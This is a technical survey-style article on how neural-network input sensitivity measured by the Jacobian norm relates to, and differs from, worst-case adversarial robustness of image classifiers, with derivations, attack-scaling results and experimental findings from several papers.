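# Average-Case Input Sensitivity and Worst-Case Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks

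## What do average-case sensitivity and worst-case robustness measure?

Average-case sensitivity and worst-case robustness measure how a trained neural network responds to small changes in its input. Average-case sensitivity is how much the network's output changes, on average, under small random changes to typical inputs. Worst-case robustness, also known as adversarial robustness, concerns whether any change within a stated size limit can make the network err. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered within that limit so that the network gets it wrong, though it looks the same to a person. Researchers have studied both measures mostly on networks that classify images, where they are also easiest to define.

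### Classifiers, error sets and the data manifold

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each picture consists of 3,072 numbers and is therefore a point in 3,072-dimensional space. The network computes a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The network predicts the class with the highest probability. Its decision boundaries are the surfaces in input space where two classes tie for the highest probability.

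Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, call the set of points that a classifier labels wrongly the error set, E. Nobody has labelled the altered pictures, so they follow the usual convention that a noisy photograph of a frog is still a frog. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, define two quantities for this set. μ(E) is the probability that a fresh input from the data distribution lands inside E, so ordinary test accuracy estimates 1 − μ(E). d(E) is the average distance from such an input to the nearest point of E. Adversarial examples are surprising because both quantities can be small at once, meaning that most pictures are close to an error even though very few are errors themselves.

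Most points in a 3,072-dimensional space look like static. Researchers commonly assume that natural images lie in a much smaller, lower-dimensional region called the data manifold, although *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, states only that data may lie near one. Nobody has a formula for the manifold of photographs. Gilmer and colleagues therefore used artificial data whose manifold they knew exactly. The points lie on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point comes from.

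### Sensitivity as the size of a derivative

The input-output Jacobian, J, is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. For CIFAR-10 it has ten rows and 3,072 columns, and the entry Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which the probability of class i changes as input j changes. Its Frobenius norm, ‖J‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) measures sensitivity by averaging this norm over test points. It uses the Jacobian of the probabilities rather than the logits because the norm for the logits predicted test performance less well.

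A short derivation shows why this norm describes the response to random noise. Add to an input x a random vector Δ whose entries are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and variance σ², and write p(x) for the vector of class probabilities. For small σ the first-order approximation gives

p(x + Δ) − p(x) ≈ JΔ.

The probability of class i therefore changes by Σⱼ JᵢⱼΔⱼ. The square of this is a double sum with terms JᵢⱼJᵢₖΔⱼΔₖ. Averaging over the noise removes every term in which j and k differ, because independent draws with mean zero have an average product of zero, and it replaces each Δⱼ² by σ². Adding up the classes leaves

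𝔼‖p(x + Δ) − p(x)‖² ≈ σ² Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ² = σ²‖J‖²,

where 𝔼 stands for the average over the noise and the bars around a vector for its ordinary length. So the squared Frobenius norm is the expected squared movement of the output per unit of noise variance. (Novak and colleagues write ε for that variance, a letter that most work on robustness keeps for the radius of a ball.) The identity holds at each point separately, and for the square of the norm. Their summary figure averages the norm without squaring it, so a handful of very sensitive inputs weighs less in that figure than it would in the expected squared change.

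The Jacobian norm can be computed without labels, which makes it attractive as an easy-to-compute indicator of how well a network will do on new data. But because the calculation ignores the correct answers, a low norm doesn't by itself show that a network is accurate. A network that outputs "frog" with the same confidence for every picture has a Jacobian of zero everywhere, yet it classifies only a tenth of CIFAR-10 correctly. Novak and colleagues avoid such cases by mostly comparing networks that classify their whole training set correctly.

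### Robustness as a distance from error

Worst-case robustness is defined for changes up to a fixed size, measured by a norm. The ℓ₂ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. All the points within distance ε of an image, in the chosen norm, form a perturbation ball around it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of defences with fixed limits of 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ₂ for CIFAR-10, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. It uses limits from earlier work, chosen so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ₂ limit, so a robustness figure means little unless one knows which norm was used.

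Ford and colleagues define a classifier's adversarial robustness as the probability that a random clean input x satisfies d(x, E) > ε, where d(x, E) is the distance from x to the nearest misclassified input. In practice, this is the share of test images with no misclassified input within distance ε, usually called robust accuracy. An image that the network already gets wrong is at distance zero and counts as a failure, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy.

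Computing that share exactly is intractable in general. Croce and colleagues note that for the usual balls the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers therefore estimate it with attacks, and the standard attack is projected gradient descent. It starts at a random point in the ball and computes the gradient of the loss (the penalty for a wrong or unconfident answer) with respect to the input. It then takes a small step that raises the loss and, if the step has left the ball, returns to the nearest point inside. It repeats this many times, often from several random starts, looking for a point that the network misclassifies.

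A successful attack proves that a network is not robust on that image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is, since a better attack might have succeeded. Attacks therefore give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The gap between this bound and the true value varies a good deal. On RobustBench, a defence named k-Winners-Take-All scores 18.50% under AutoAttack, the leaderboard's fixed sequence of four attacks, but 7.40% under a heavier search. Lower bounds come from verifiers, programs that prove mathematically that the network makes no error within a ball around an image. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the proportion of images for which such a proof succeeds. The two bounds are sometimes close. RobustBench lists one small network with 32.24% provable accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under attack, though it classifies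 only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Croce and colleagues leave lower bounds out of their benchmark because these bounds often underestimate robustness significantly.

For an ordinarily trained network the leaderboard, as of April 2026, gives 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% within the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The entry at the top has 93.68% and 73.71%. It owes its robustness to adversarial training, a method that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast as a problem with two nested parts. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average loss 𝔼[L(θ, x, y)] over inputs x with labels y. Adversarial training minimises

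𝔼[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where S is the set of allowed changes. The attack handles the inner maximum: it alters each training image against the network as it currently stands, and the network then learns from the altered image under the original label.

### How the two measures differ

Average-case sensitivity and worst-case robustness differ in at least four ways, and a study can vary one of them without changing the others.

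The most familiar difference concerns direction. The Frobenius norm pools the response over all directions in input space, whereas an attacker needs only one direction that works. To first order, the largest change in output per unit of Euclidean distance is the largest singular value of J, which depends only on the most sensitive direction. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) isolates this difference by defining two distances for the same image and network. The first is the shortest step in any direction that changes the label, and the second is the shortest such step along a single line drawn at random.

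The phrase "worst case" can mislead, because the adversary in these definitions chooses the perturbation but not the input. Both kinds of measure average over inputs. The Jacobian norm is averaged over test points, so a low average does not guarantee a low value at any one of them. Robust accuracy counts an input only if no perturbation in the ball causes an error, but the final figure is still a share of inputs drawn from the ordinary distribution. Mądry and colleagues' objective likewise takes the maximum over perturbations for each input, then the expectation over inputs. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) relies on averaging even more. It measures the mean, over inputs, of the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's label, so a few inputs that tolerate large perturbations can offset many that tolerate only small ones. *Algorithms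 for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses "average-case" differently, to describe ordinary training, which need not involve any perturbation.

The two measures also differ in scale. A Jacobian describes the network in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of a point, while worst-case robustness concerns a perturbation ball of definite size, and the slope at the ball's centre need not persist to its edge. This matters with a softmax, because its output is nearly flat where the network is confident and steep close to a decision boundary. An image can lie in a flat region even when a steep region is well inside the ball around it.

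The remaining difference is that average-case sensitivity measures changes in the network's output, while worst-case robustness depends on changes in the label. If an image's top probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the output has changed a lot but the label is the same. Sensitivity, as measured by the Jacobian norm, can also fall sharply without any gain in robustness. Suppose that a network with two classes has a gap of 2 between its logits at some image, and multiply all its logits by five. No decision boundary moves, so the error set and every distance to it stay the same. But the gap is now 10, so the softmax saturates and the Jacobian norm at that image drops by a factor of more than 400.

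Some widely used measures combine features of both sides. Ford and colleagues define corruption robustness as the probability that a model correctly classifies a randomly corrupted image, such as one with Gaussian noise of a given strength. Like the Jacobian norm, this measure averages over random directions, but like robust accuracy, it involves changes of finite size and requires labels. RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for such corruptions, which Croce and colleagues score "in the average-case fashion", with no attacker choosing the change. A correlation between corruption robustness and adversarial robustness is therefore mainly evidence about how random directions relate to worst-case ones, and it does not automatically extend to the Jacobian norm.

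### The distinction that Novak and colleagues drew

Novak and colleagues set out to explain why large networks often generalise better than small ones. They reported that the Jacobian norm, a measure of sensitivity to inputs, correlates with generalisation across thousands of networks. They acknowledge that work on adversarial examples also involves input sensitivity, since several attacks look for errors in the directions to which a network is most sensitive, and some defences penalise sensitivity during training. But that work, they write, relates highly specific perturbations to a similarly specific kind of generalisation, "performance on a very small, adversarial subset of the data manifold", whereas they analyse average-case sensitivity and typical generalisation, meaning accuracy on fresh inputs drawn at random from the data distribution.

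Novak and colleagues draw two contrasts here, between adversarially chosen and random perturbations, and between performance on a small set of hard inputs and performance on typical inputs. They suggest that each kind of perturbation corresponds to its own kind of generalisation. They offer this idea to place their work in context and do not test it, since none of their experiments includes an attack. They also qualify it in the next sentence, acknowledging that certain measures of adversarial robustness had recently been found to correlate with generalisation, and citing three works, including Gilmer and colleagues' study of the spheres.

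The claim and the concession don't explain how a network can barely react to random changes and still fail on a chosen change that is no larger. They also leave open whether a low Jacobian norm, which accompanies good test accuracy, also accompanies a greater distance to the nearest error, and whether training that lowers the norm makes a network harder to attack. The phrase about a small subset of the data manifold is accurate only if adversarial examples lie on the manifold, and several of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues discuss are based on the opposite assumption. If some adversarial measures do track ordinary generalisation, it is still unclear which ones do, on what data, and whether improving a network's typical behaviour ever improves its worst-case behaviour.

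## Why can a network resist typical perturbations and fail on chosen ones?

An attacker can align a perturbation with the network's gradient, whereas a random perturbation in a space of thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to it. This explains most of the difference in effect between adversarial perturbations and random noise. But the Jacobian norm can be a poor guide to robustness even when direction doesn't matter, because a derivative at a point doesn't describe how far away the decision boundary is or how the network behaves between the point and the boundary.

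### Chosen and random directions

The simplest case is a linear score, f(x) = g·x + b, whose sign decides between two classes. Close to an input, the gap between two logits is roughly linear too, with g as its gradient. A step δ changes the score by g·δ. Of all steps of length 1, the one along g increases the score most, by ‖g‖.

A random step does much less. Let v be a vector of length 1 with a uniformly random direction, and turn the axes so that g lies along the first of them. Then g·v = ‖g‖v₁. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so that average is 1/d, and

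𝔼(g·v)² = ‖g‖²/d.

The typical effect of a random unit step is therefore ‖g‖/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072, so √d ≈ 55. Random noise has to be about 55 times as long as a chosen perturbation to move the score as far, and half the time it moves the score away from the boundary.

A similar gap appears in the ℓ∞ norm. An attacker who can change every number by up to ε will match each change to the sign of the corresponding entry of g, which moves the score by ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. If the signs are random, most of these terms cancel, and the score typically moves by only ε‖g‖. If the entries of g look like Gaussian draws, the attacker's movement is about √(2d/π) times the typical one, or 44 times for CIFAR-10. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*, proved that a gap of order √d appears for a whole family of norms that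 includes both ℓ₂ and ℓ∞, provided that the linear classifier's weight vector points in a random direction. Without this condition, the ℓ∞ gap can disappear, as it does when a classifier uses only one pixel value, because g then has a single nonzero entry and nothing cancels.

It is tempting to blame the Frobenius norm for pooling all directions, but the pooling costs very little. The class probabilities always add up to 1, so the rows of J add up to zero, and a network with K classes has a Jacobian of rank at most K − 1. Such a matrix has at most K − 1 nonzero singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, and

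s₁² ≤ ‖J‖² = s₁² + s₂² + … ≤ (K − 1)s₁².

The factor of 55 comes from the length of the noise. Noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate moves the output by about σ‖J‖, but it is about σ√d long, so it moves the output by only about ‖J‖/√d per unit of length. A chosen step moves the output by s₁ per unit of length, where s₁ is the largest singular value, also known as the spectral norm. With ten classes, s₁ is at least a third of the Frobenius norm ‖J‖, so the difference between the two norms accounts for at most a factor of three. On CIFAR-10 the chosen step is thus between 18 and 55 times as effective as noise of the same length. Because s₁ is at most ‖J‖, a small Jacobian norm at an input also limits what an attacker can do to the probabilities there, as long as the step is short enough for the derivative to apply.

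### Noise and a flat boundary

To get from changes in a score to errors, one has to say where the boundary is. The half-space model treats the error set near an input as everything beyond a flat boundary at distance D. Let n be the unit vector that points straight at this boundary, and add Gaussian noise Δ with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The noisy input is an error exactly when n·Δ > D. Since n has length 1, n·Δ is a Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ in any number of dimensions, so

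error rate under noise = Φ(−D/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

Suppose a classifier has a flat decision boundary near a CIFAR-10 picture and gets 1% of the picture's noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1. Since Φ(−2.33) ≈ 0.01, the boundary is at a distance D ≈ 0.23. The noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54, about 24 times that distance. A single flat boundary is therefore enough for the network to withstand 99% of random perturbations about 5.5 long and still fail on a chosen one about 0.23 long. For the boundary to lie beyond RobustBench's ℓ₂ limit of 0.5, the error rate at this noise level would have to be below Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million.

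If the noise is k times as long as D, then σ = kD/√d and the error rate is Φ(−√d/k). For d = 3,072 this gives:

| Length of the noise, as a multiple of D | D/σ | Error rate under noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.4 | effectively zero |
| 10 | 5.54 | about 1.5 in 100 million |
| 24 | 2.31 | about 1% |
| 55 | 1.01 | about 16% |

Testing a network with random perturbations of the attacker's size will therefore find no errors, even after billions of draws. Larger perturbations do cause errors, and the formula uses their frequency to predict a distance. Ford and colleagues tested this prediction on trained image classifiers.

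The calculation assumes noise of equal strength in every direction. For other Gaussian noise, the σ in the formula becomes the standard deviation along n, and the gap shrinks if the noise is concentrated in directions that the classifier uses. Franceschi and colleagues tested uneven noise on VGG-19, a deep network trained on ImageNet photographs, each represented by about 150,000 numbers. They added noise only to nearly white pixels and increased it until 15% of the noisy copies changed label. For most of the 30,000 images, the noise length at which this happened was between ½√d and 2√d times the smallest adversarial perturbation, as their theory predicted. For images with many white pixels, the ratio sometimes exceeded 2√d. They suspect that white pixels often belong to the background and are therefore correlated with the decision boundaries, which breaks the assumption of a random direction.

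### Saturation

In the linear picture, an input's distance to the boundary is |z|/‖∇z‖, where z is the gap between two logits and ‖∇z‖ is the length of its gradient. Sensitivity is measured by the Jacobian of the probabilities. With two classes, the probability is s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and its gradient has length s(z)(1 − s(z))‖∇z‖, which is close to e⁻ᶻ‖∇z‖ when the network is confident. For a given ‖∇z‖, a wider gap therefore lowers the sensitivity exponentially but increases the distance only linearly.

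Two classifiers at the same input show how far apart this can drive the measures. One has a steep logit and a wide gap, the other a gentle logit and a narrow gap:

| | Logit gap | Gradient of the gap | Probability | Gradient of the probability | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 10 | 50 | 0.99995 | 0.0023 | 0.2 |
| Gentle | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 1.0 |

The steep classifier has a probability gradient about 87 times smaller than the gentle classifier's, but its boundary is five times closer, so the two measures rank the classifiers in opposite orders. A step of 0.2 in the worst direction lowers the steep classifier's probability from 0.99995 to 0.5, but the gentle classifier's only from 0.73 to 0.69. Random noise doesn't reveal this weakness either. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.01 has a length of about 0.55, nearly three times the distance to the steep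 classifier's boundary, yet the steep classifier's error rate under this noise is Φ(−20), which is effectively zero.

Ordinary training pushes networks towards saturation. The logistic loss, the usual training loss for two classes, never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps widening the gap on inputs the network already classifies correctly. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, point out that the gradient of this loss decays exponentially as the output grows, so training effectively stops once the smallest gap on the training data reaches about the square of log d. By then the predicted probabilities also barely change with the input. Most of the networks that Novak and colleagues compared fit their training data perfectly, so they are probably saturated at a large share of their test points.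 Some of the variation in their Jacobian norms may therefore reflect confidence rather than distance from error.

### Averages over inputs

Suppose that a network has a Jacobian norm of 0.01 at 990 test images and 5 at the other ten, for an average of 0.06. A second network with a norm of 0.1 at every image has a higher average, so it counts as more sensitive, although the first network is fifty times as sensitive at its ten fragile images as the second is at any image. Averaging the squared norm reverses the order, giving 0.25 for the first network and 0.01 for the second.

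Error rates under noise have the same weakness. An average error rate cannot be converted into a typical distance without knowing how the errors are spread over the inputs. Suppose 98 of 100 pictures are at distance 0.6 from a flat boundary and the other two lie on it. At σ = 0.1, the two on the boundary are misclassified in half of all draws and the others almost never, so the overall error rate is 1%. This matches the rate in the earlier example with the boundary at 0.23, but now 98% of the pictures remain correctly classified under every perturbation up to 0.5.

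Averaging over inputs explains only a small part of this difference. An average can hide a minority of fragile inputs, but an ordinarily trained network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 0.0% on CIFAR-10, so practically every image is close to one the network misclassifies.

### Curvature, and searches in a random subspace

When the logit gap is curved, its derivative at a test point can fail to reveal a nearby decision boundary. Suppose the logit gap at distance t along some direction is z(t) = 5 − 500t². The slope at t = 0 is zero, so a linear approximation predicts no boundary in that direction, yet the gap reaches zero at t = 0.1. The Jacobian at the test point doesn't capture this curvature, and averaging over more test points doesn't help.

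Curvature also determines whether random and chosen perturbations differ in effect. If the gap were 5 − 500‖δ‖² for every perturbation δ, the boundary would be a sphere of radius 0.1 around the picture, and any step of that length would reach it, whether random or chosen. The factor √d requires a boundary that stays nearly flat over the full length of the random perturbation.

*Robustness of classifiers*, by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, contains a theorem on how flat it must be. The theorem covers the whole range between random noise and the worst case. One draws a random subspace of m dimensions and lets the attacker search for the smallest successful perturbation inside it. For a linear score the result takes one step. The attacker can use only the part of g that lies in the subspace, and the argument that gave 1/d for one direction gives this part a squared length of about (m/d)‖g‖².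 If r is the length of the smallest perturbation without any restriction, the smallest one in the subspace has length

r_S ≈ √(d/m) · r.

Setting m = 1 gives the factor √d for a single random line, and m = d is the unrestricted attack. With m = 0.01d, the factor is only 10. On CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, an attacker confined to 31 random directions needs a perturbation about ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker does, which may still be too small to notice.

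The approximation is tight only when m is large. For linear classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues prove that when m is at least 250, r_S²/r² lies between 0.8 and 1.3 times d/m with a probability of at least 90% for any one pair of classes. For a single random line (m = 1), the same formulas give a range from about 0.3√d to 33√d for r_S/r, because a random line can run almost parallel to the boundary.

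For curved boundaries they measure curvature with balls. At each point of the boundary between two classes, take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays inside one class's region, and use whichever side has the smaller ball. Let R be the smallest radius that occurs anywhere on the boundary. The curvature is then κ = 1/R, which is zero for a plane. The condition is that

κ · r_k ≤ (0.2/ζ)(m/d)

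for every class k close enough to matter, where r_k is the distance to the boundary with class k and ζ is a factor close to 1 for large m. Given this, r_S again lies close to √(d/m) · r with high probability, within factors of 0.875 and 1.45 for large m.

A rough calculation shows where the condition comes from. A perturbation inside the subspace travels a distance of √(d/m) · r, nearly all of it sideways. A sphere of radius R departs from its tangent plane by about s²/2R over a sideways distance s, which here equals (d/m)r²/2R. With ζ = 1, the condition requires R to be at least 5(d/m)r, which keeps the departure to at most a tenth of r. For m = 0.01d, the radius must be at least 500 times r, the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. The condition is severe for a single random line on CIFAR-10, where the radius must be more than 15,000 times r.

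Fawzi and colleagues tested the factor on four trained networks: two versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, for CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the larger VGG-F and VGG-19 for ImageNet. For 1,000 random images per network, they searched for the smallest perturbation within a subspace and the smallest without that restriction. They divided the first size by the second and multiplied the result by √(m/d), which should give 1. For subspaces from d/4 down to d/100 dimensions, the averages lay between 1.00 and 1.10. The highest average, for LeNet on CIFAR-10 at d/100, had a standard deviation of 0.19.

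This is good evidence for the factor and weaker evidence for the flatness that is supposed to explain it. The experiments did not measure κ, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. The evidence for flatness comes instead from plots of two-dimensional slices of the boundary, each spanned by a minimal perturbation and a perturbation along a random direction. The boundary looked nearly straight in these slices, except where the boundaries of different classes met. But a slice along a random direction could easily miss a few directions in which the boundary curves strongly, and κ is defined by the most curved point on the entire boundary. A network may therefore well satisfy the theorem's conclusion without meeting its condition.

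Franceschi and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that near the input the boundary lies, with high probability, between two parallel planes. They fitted one constant on a linear classifier for MNIST and used it to predict how much uniform noise VGG-19 tolerates before 1.5% of noisy copies change label. On 200 ImageNet images, the prediction was accurate for every norm they tried. Because rounding errors behave much like random noise, they also predicted how coarsely an image's colour values can be rounded without changing its label. Most images kept their label with only three bits per value, although the distortion was clearly visible.

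Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) studied the same scaling in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* by measuring how often an attack succeeds. They ran projected gradient descent inside random subspaces on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, varying the size limit ε and the number of dimensions m. For the ℓ₂ norm, the success rate depended on ε and m almost entirely through ε√(m/d), as the theorem suggests. For ℓ∞ it depended on ε · m/d, so an attacker who can change only a hundredth of the pixels must change each one a hundred times as much. A linear classifier again explains the difference, because the effect of an ℓ∞ attack is proportional to the sum of |gᵢ| over the coordinates it may change, and an attack on a hundredth of the coordinates has a hundredth of the effect. With ε fixed, success fell substantially only when m dropped below about 10% of d. The rule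 worked less well for the ℓ₁ norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes.

Given these results, Novak and colleagues' description of adversarial perturbations as highly specific fits only the shortest one. A random subspace with one hundredth of the dimensions almost always contains another that is only about ten times longer. Practical attacks exploit this. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), a theoretical study of the phenomenon, cites an attack called SimBA that perturbs as few as 1,665 random coordinates of an ImageNet picture, about 1% of the total, and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time.

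### Networks that nobody has trained

None of the geometry above depends on what a network has learned. A linear classifier with a random weight vector w and no constant term has its boundary at distance |w·x|/‖w‖ from an input x. This distance is typically about ‖x‖/√d. A mid-grey CIFAR-10 picture, with every value at 0.5, has length 27.7, so the boundary is typically about 0.5 away, which is RobustBench's ℓ₂ limit.

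Mathematicians first proved comparable results for random deep networks in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image, are harder to analyse because their weights repeat. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities on SO(d)*, considers inputs with d numbers, or channels, at each position. One theorem covers networks with a random convolutional first layer and odd activation functions, such as the arctangent, where negating the input negates the output. With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−τ²/32), some input within a distance of τ‖x‖/√(d − 2) from a given input x produces an output of the opposite sign, unless the output at x is exactly zero. There can be any number of later layers, of any width. The proof uses isoperimetry,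 the fact that in high dimensions nearly every point is close to any set that fills half the space. A companion theorem covers networks of constant depth with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values by zero. Both theorems show that such inputs exist but don't provide a way to find them.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) gives a method for finding adversarial perturbations and a shorter distance to them. In the random networks it studies, a single gradient step reverses the output sign with probability at least 0.95. If most input values are well away from zero, the step is of order ‖x‖/√N, where N is the number of input values across all positions and channels. This is the same order as for the random linear classifier. The proof extends the linear argument by bounding how much the gradient can change near x.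 With high probability, the output at x is at most a constant a in magnitude, the gradient there has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient is therefore at least 2C/3 long throughout that ball. Following it for a distance of 2a/C moves the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to carry it past zero.

Real image classifiers often don't meet the theorems' conditions. Daniely and Mehalel assume a constant number of layers, widths that do not increase much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. Colour photographs have three channels per position, but Daniely's theorem for odd activations assumes an even number, and the other results require the number of channels to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the image's size.

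Random networks fail on chosen perturbations but also resist typical ones. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020) studied networks with random weights in the limit of very wide layers. They proved that the nearest boundary is, with high probability, at least of order ‖x‖/√N away, up to logarithmic factors, and that one can move a constant fraction of ‖x‖ in any direction fixed in advance without crossing a boundary. If the network keeps the image's full resolution until its final layers, their formula gives a distance of about 30% of ‖x‖ in such a direction, with probability at least one half.

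A network can be fragile in this sense without any training. But the theorems concern a change in the sign of the output, and an untrained network has not learned any correct answers that a perturbation could change. Melamed and colleagues object that such results might explain why networks are fragile at the start of training but not why they are fragile at the end. The evidence on the effect of training is mixed. De Palma and colleagues trained networks on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared them with random networks of the same design. Training hardly changed the median distance to the boundary for MNIST, but it brought the boundary closer by a factor of about three for CIFAR-10. Adversarial training can move the boundary farther away, as the top entry on RobustBench demonstrates, so the starting weights do not determine how robust a network will be.

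Melamed and colleagues analyse a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained on data confined to a flat subspace of the input space. Each gradient update to a hidden unit's weights is a combination of training inputs, so it lies within that subspace, and the part of the weights perpendicular to the data keeps its random initial value throughout training. As a result, the trained network has large gradients in directions in which the data never vary, and small perturbations in those directions can change its answer. Starting from smaller weights, or penalising large weights during training, shrinks the perpendicular part and makes the network more robust to such perturbations. The proof that a perturbation changes the answer requires at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d) perpendicular dimensions for m hidden units and d input values. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input values, this allows at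 most eight hidden units if the logarithm is natural, although their experiments suggest that the effects of initial scale and regularisation may extend to deeper networks.

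## What does average sensitivity predict, and what does lowering it achieve?

Among image classifiers trained in the usual way, those with a lower Jacobian norm tend to make fewer errors on new images. The evidence comes mainly from fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. Researchers have also lowered sensitivity deliberately by adding a penalty on derivatives to the training loss. Such penalties make networks harder to attack, but they barely improve test accuracy, and strong ones can reduce it. On ImageNet, one such penalty comes within five percentage points of adversarial training.

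### The survey of fully connected networks

Novak and colleagues compared 2,160 networks that all classified the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly. The one that did best on test images had roughly 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest network able to fit the training set, although classical theory would expect the larger network to overfit. Training loss didn't explain the difference, since the best network's loss was many orders of magnitude higher than that of networks that generalised worse. The researchers therefore looked for a property of the learned function.

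Their largest experiment consisted of 335,671 training runs with randomly chosen settings, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. The networks were 1 to 65,536 units wide and 2 to 65 layers deep. The runs also differed in activation function, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and the scale of the initial weights. A smaller experiment, with 144 configurations per dataset, extended the comparison to MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing.

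Novak and colleagues tested whether the Jacobian norm predicts the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. For a network with perfect training accuracy, the gap is its error rate on test images. On all four datasets, networks with a higher Jacobian norm had a larger gap. Their scatter plots show this relationship, which they describe as strong.

A second measure of sensitivity predicted generalisation less well. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions, and within each region its logits are a linear function of the input. The input passes from one region to the next when a hidden unit switches on or off. Novak and colleagues counted these switches along a closed path through horizontally shifted copies of a test image. Across networks of different sizes, the count did not generally correlate with the generalisation gap, because a network with more units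 has more switches to count.

### Paired comparisons and paths between digits

Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one setting: true or random training labels, training with or without data augmentation (randomly shifted and flipped copies of the training images), ReLU or HardSigmoid as the activation function, and small batches or the full training set at every step. In each comparison, the setting that reduced the generalisation gap also reduced the Jacobian norm. They were surprised that ReLU gave a lower norm than HardSigmoid, because one might expect HardSigmoid, whose output stays between 0 and 1, to make a network less sensitive.

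Two of these comparisons are harder to interpret than the others. Few networks trained with augmentation reached perfect training accuracy, so a smaller gap could have reflected a worse fit, but Novak and colleagues checked that augmentation had also raised test accuracy. The full-batch networks were trained with a different optimiser, L-BFGS, so comparing them with the small-batch networks doesn't isolate the effect of batch size. In every pair, the change of setting could have affected the norm and the gap separately, so the pairs show that the two move together under several kinds of change, but not that lowering the norm reduces the gap.

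One possible reason they move together is that ordinary training already favours smooth functions. *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (2021) argues that input noise, label noise and the optimisation method all lower a closely related measure, even without an explicit penalty.

Novak and colleagues studied how sensitivity changes away from the data by training a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and measuring its Jacobian norm along ellipses in input space. Each ellipse passed through three training digits of different classes, three training digits of the same class, or random locations. The norm dropped sharply near the training digits and stayed uniform along the random ellipses. It was lower between digits of the same class than between digits of different classes.

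Part of this pattern follows from the task. An ellipse through three classes has to cross decision boundaries, where the class probabilities change quickly, whereas the softmax is usually saturated at the training points. But Novak and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted switching hidden units, which doesn't involve the softmax, so saturation can't be the whole explanation.

### Single images

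A formula in the appendix to Novak and colleagues' paper describes how the Jacobian norm depends on the network's confidence at a single image. Let p be the probability that the network gives to the correct class y, and let z_j and p_j be the logit and the probability of class j. Differentiating the softmax gives

∇p = p(∇z_y − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ).

If the logits' gradients all have about the same length, √M, and are roughly perpendicular to one another, as the calculation tacitly requires, then for ten classes the gradient of a class's probability, ∇p, has a length between about 1.05 and 1.41 times √M · p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½ and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The gradient of the correct class's probability is therefore small both when the network is confidently right and when it is confidently wrong.

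In measurements on 1,000 test images per dataset, with five networks each, the images with the highest Jacobian norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. When two classes share nearly all the probability, the norm contains a factor of about p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. This factor is 0.0099 for a correct answer with p = 0.99 and about 10⁻⁶ for a mistake with p = 10⁻⁶, so the norm at the mistake is about 10,000 times smaller if the other factors are equal. A high norm is therefore a useful sign that an image may be misclassified, but a low norm doesn't show that the answer is right.

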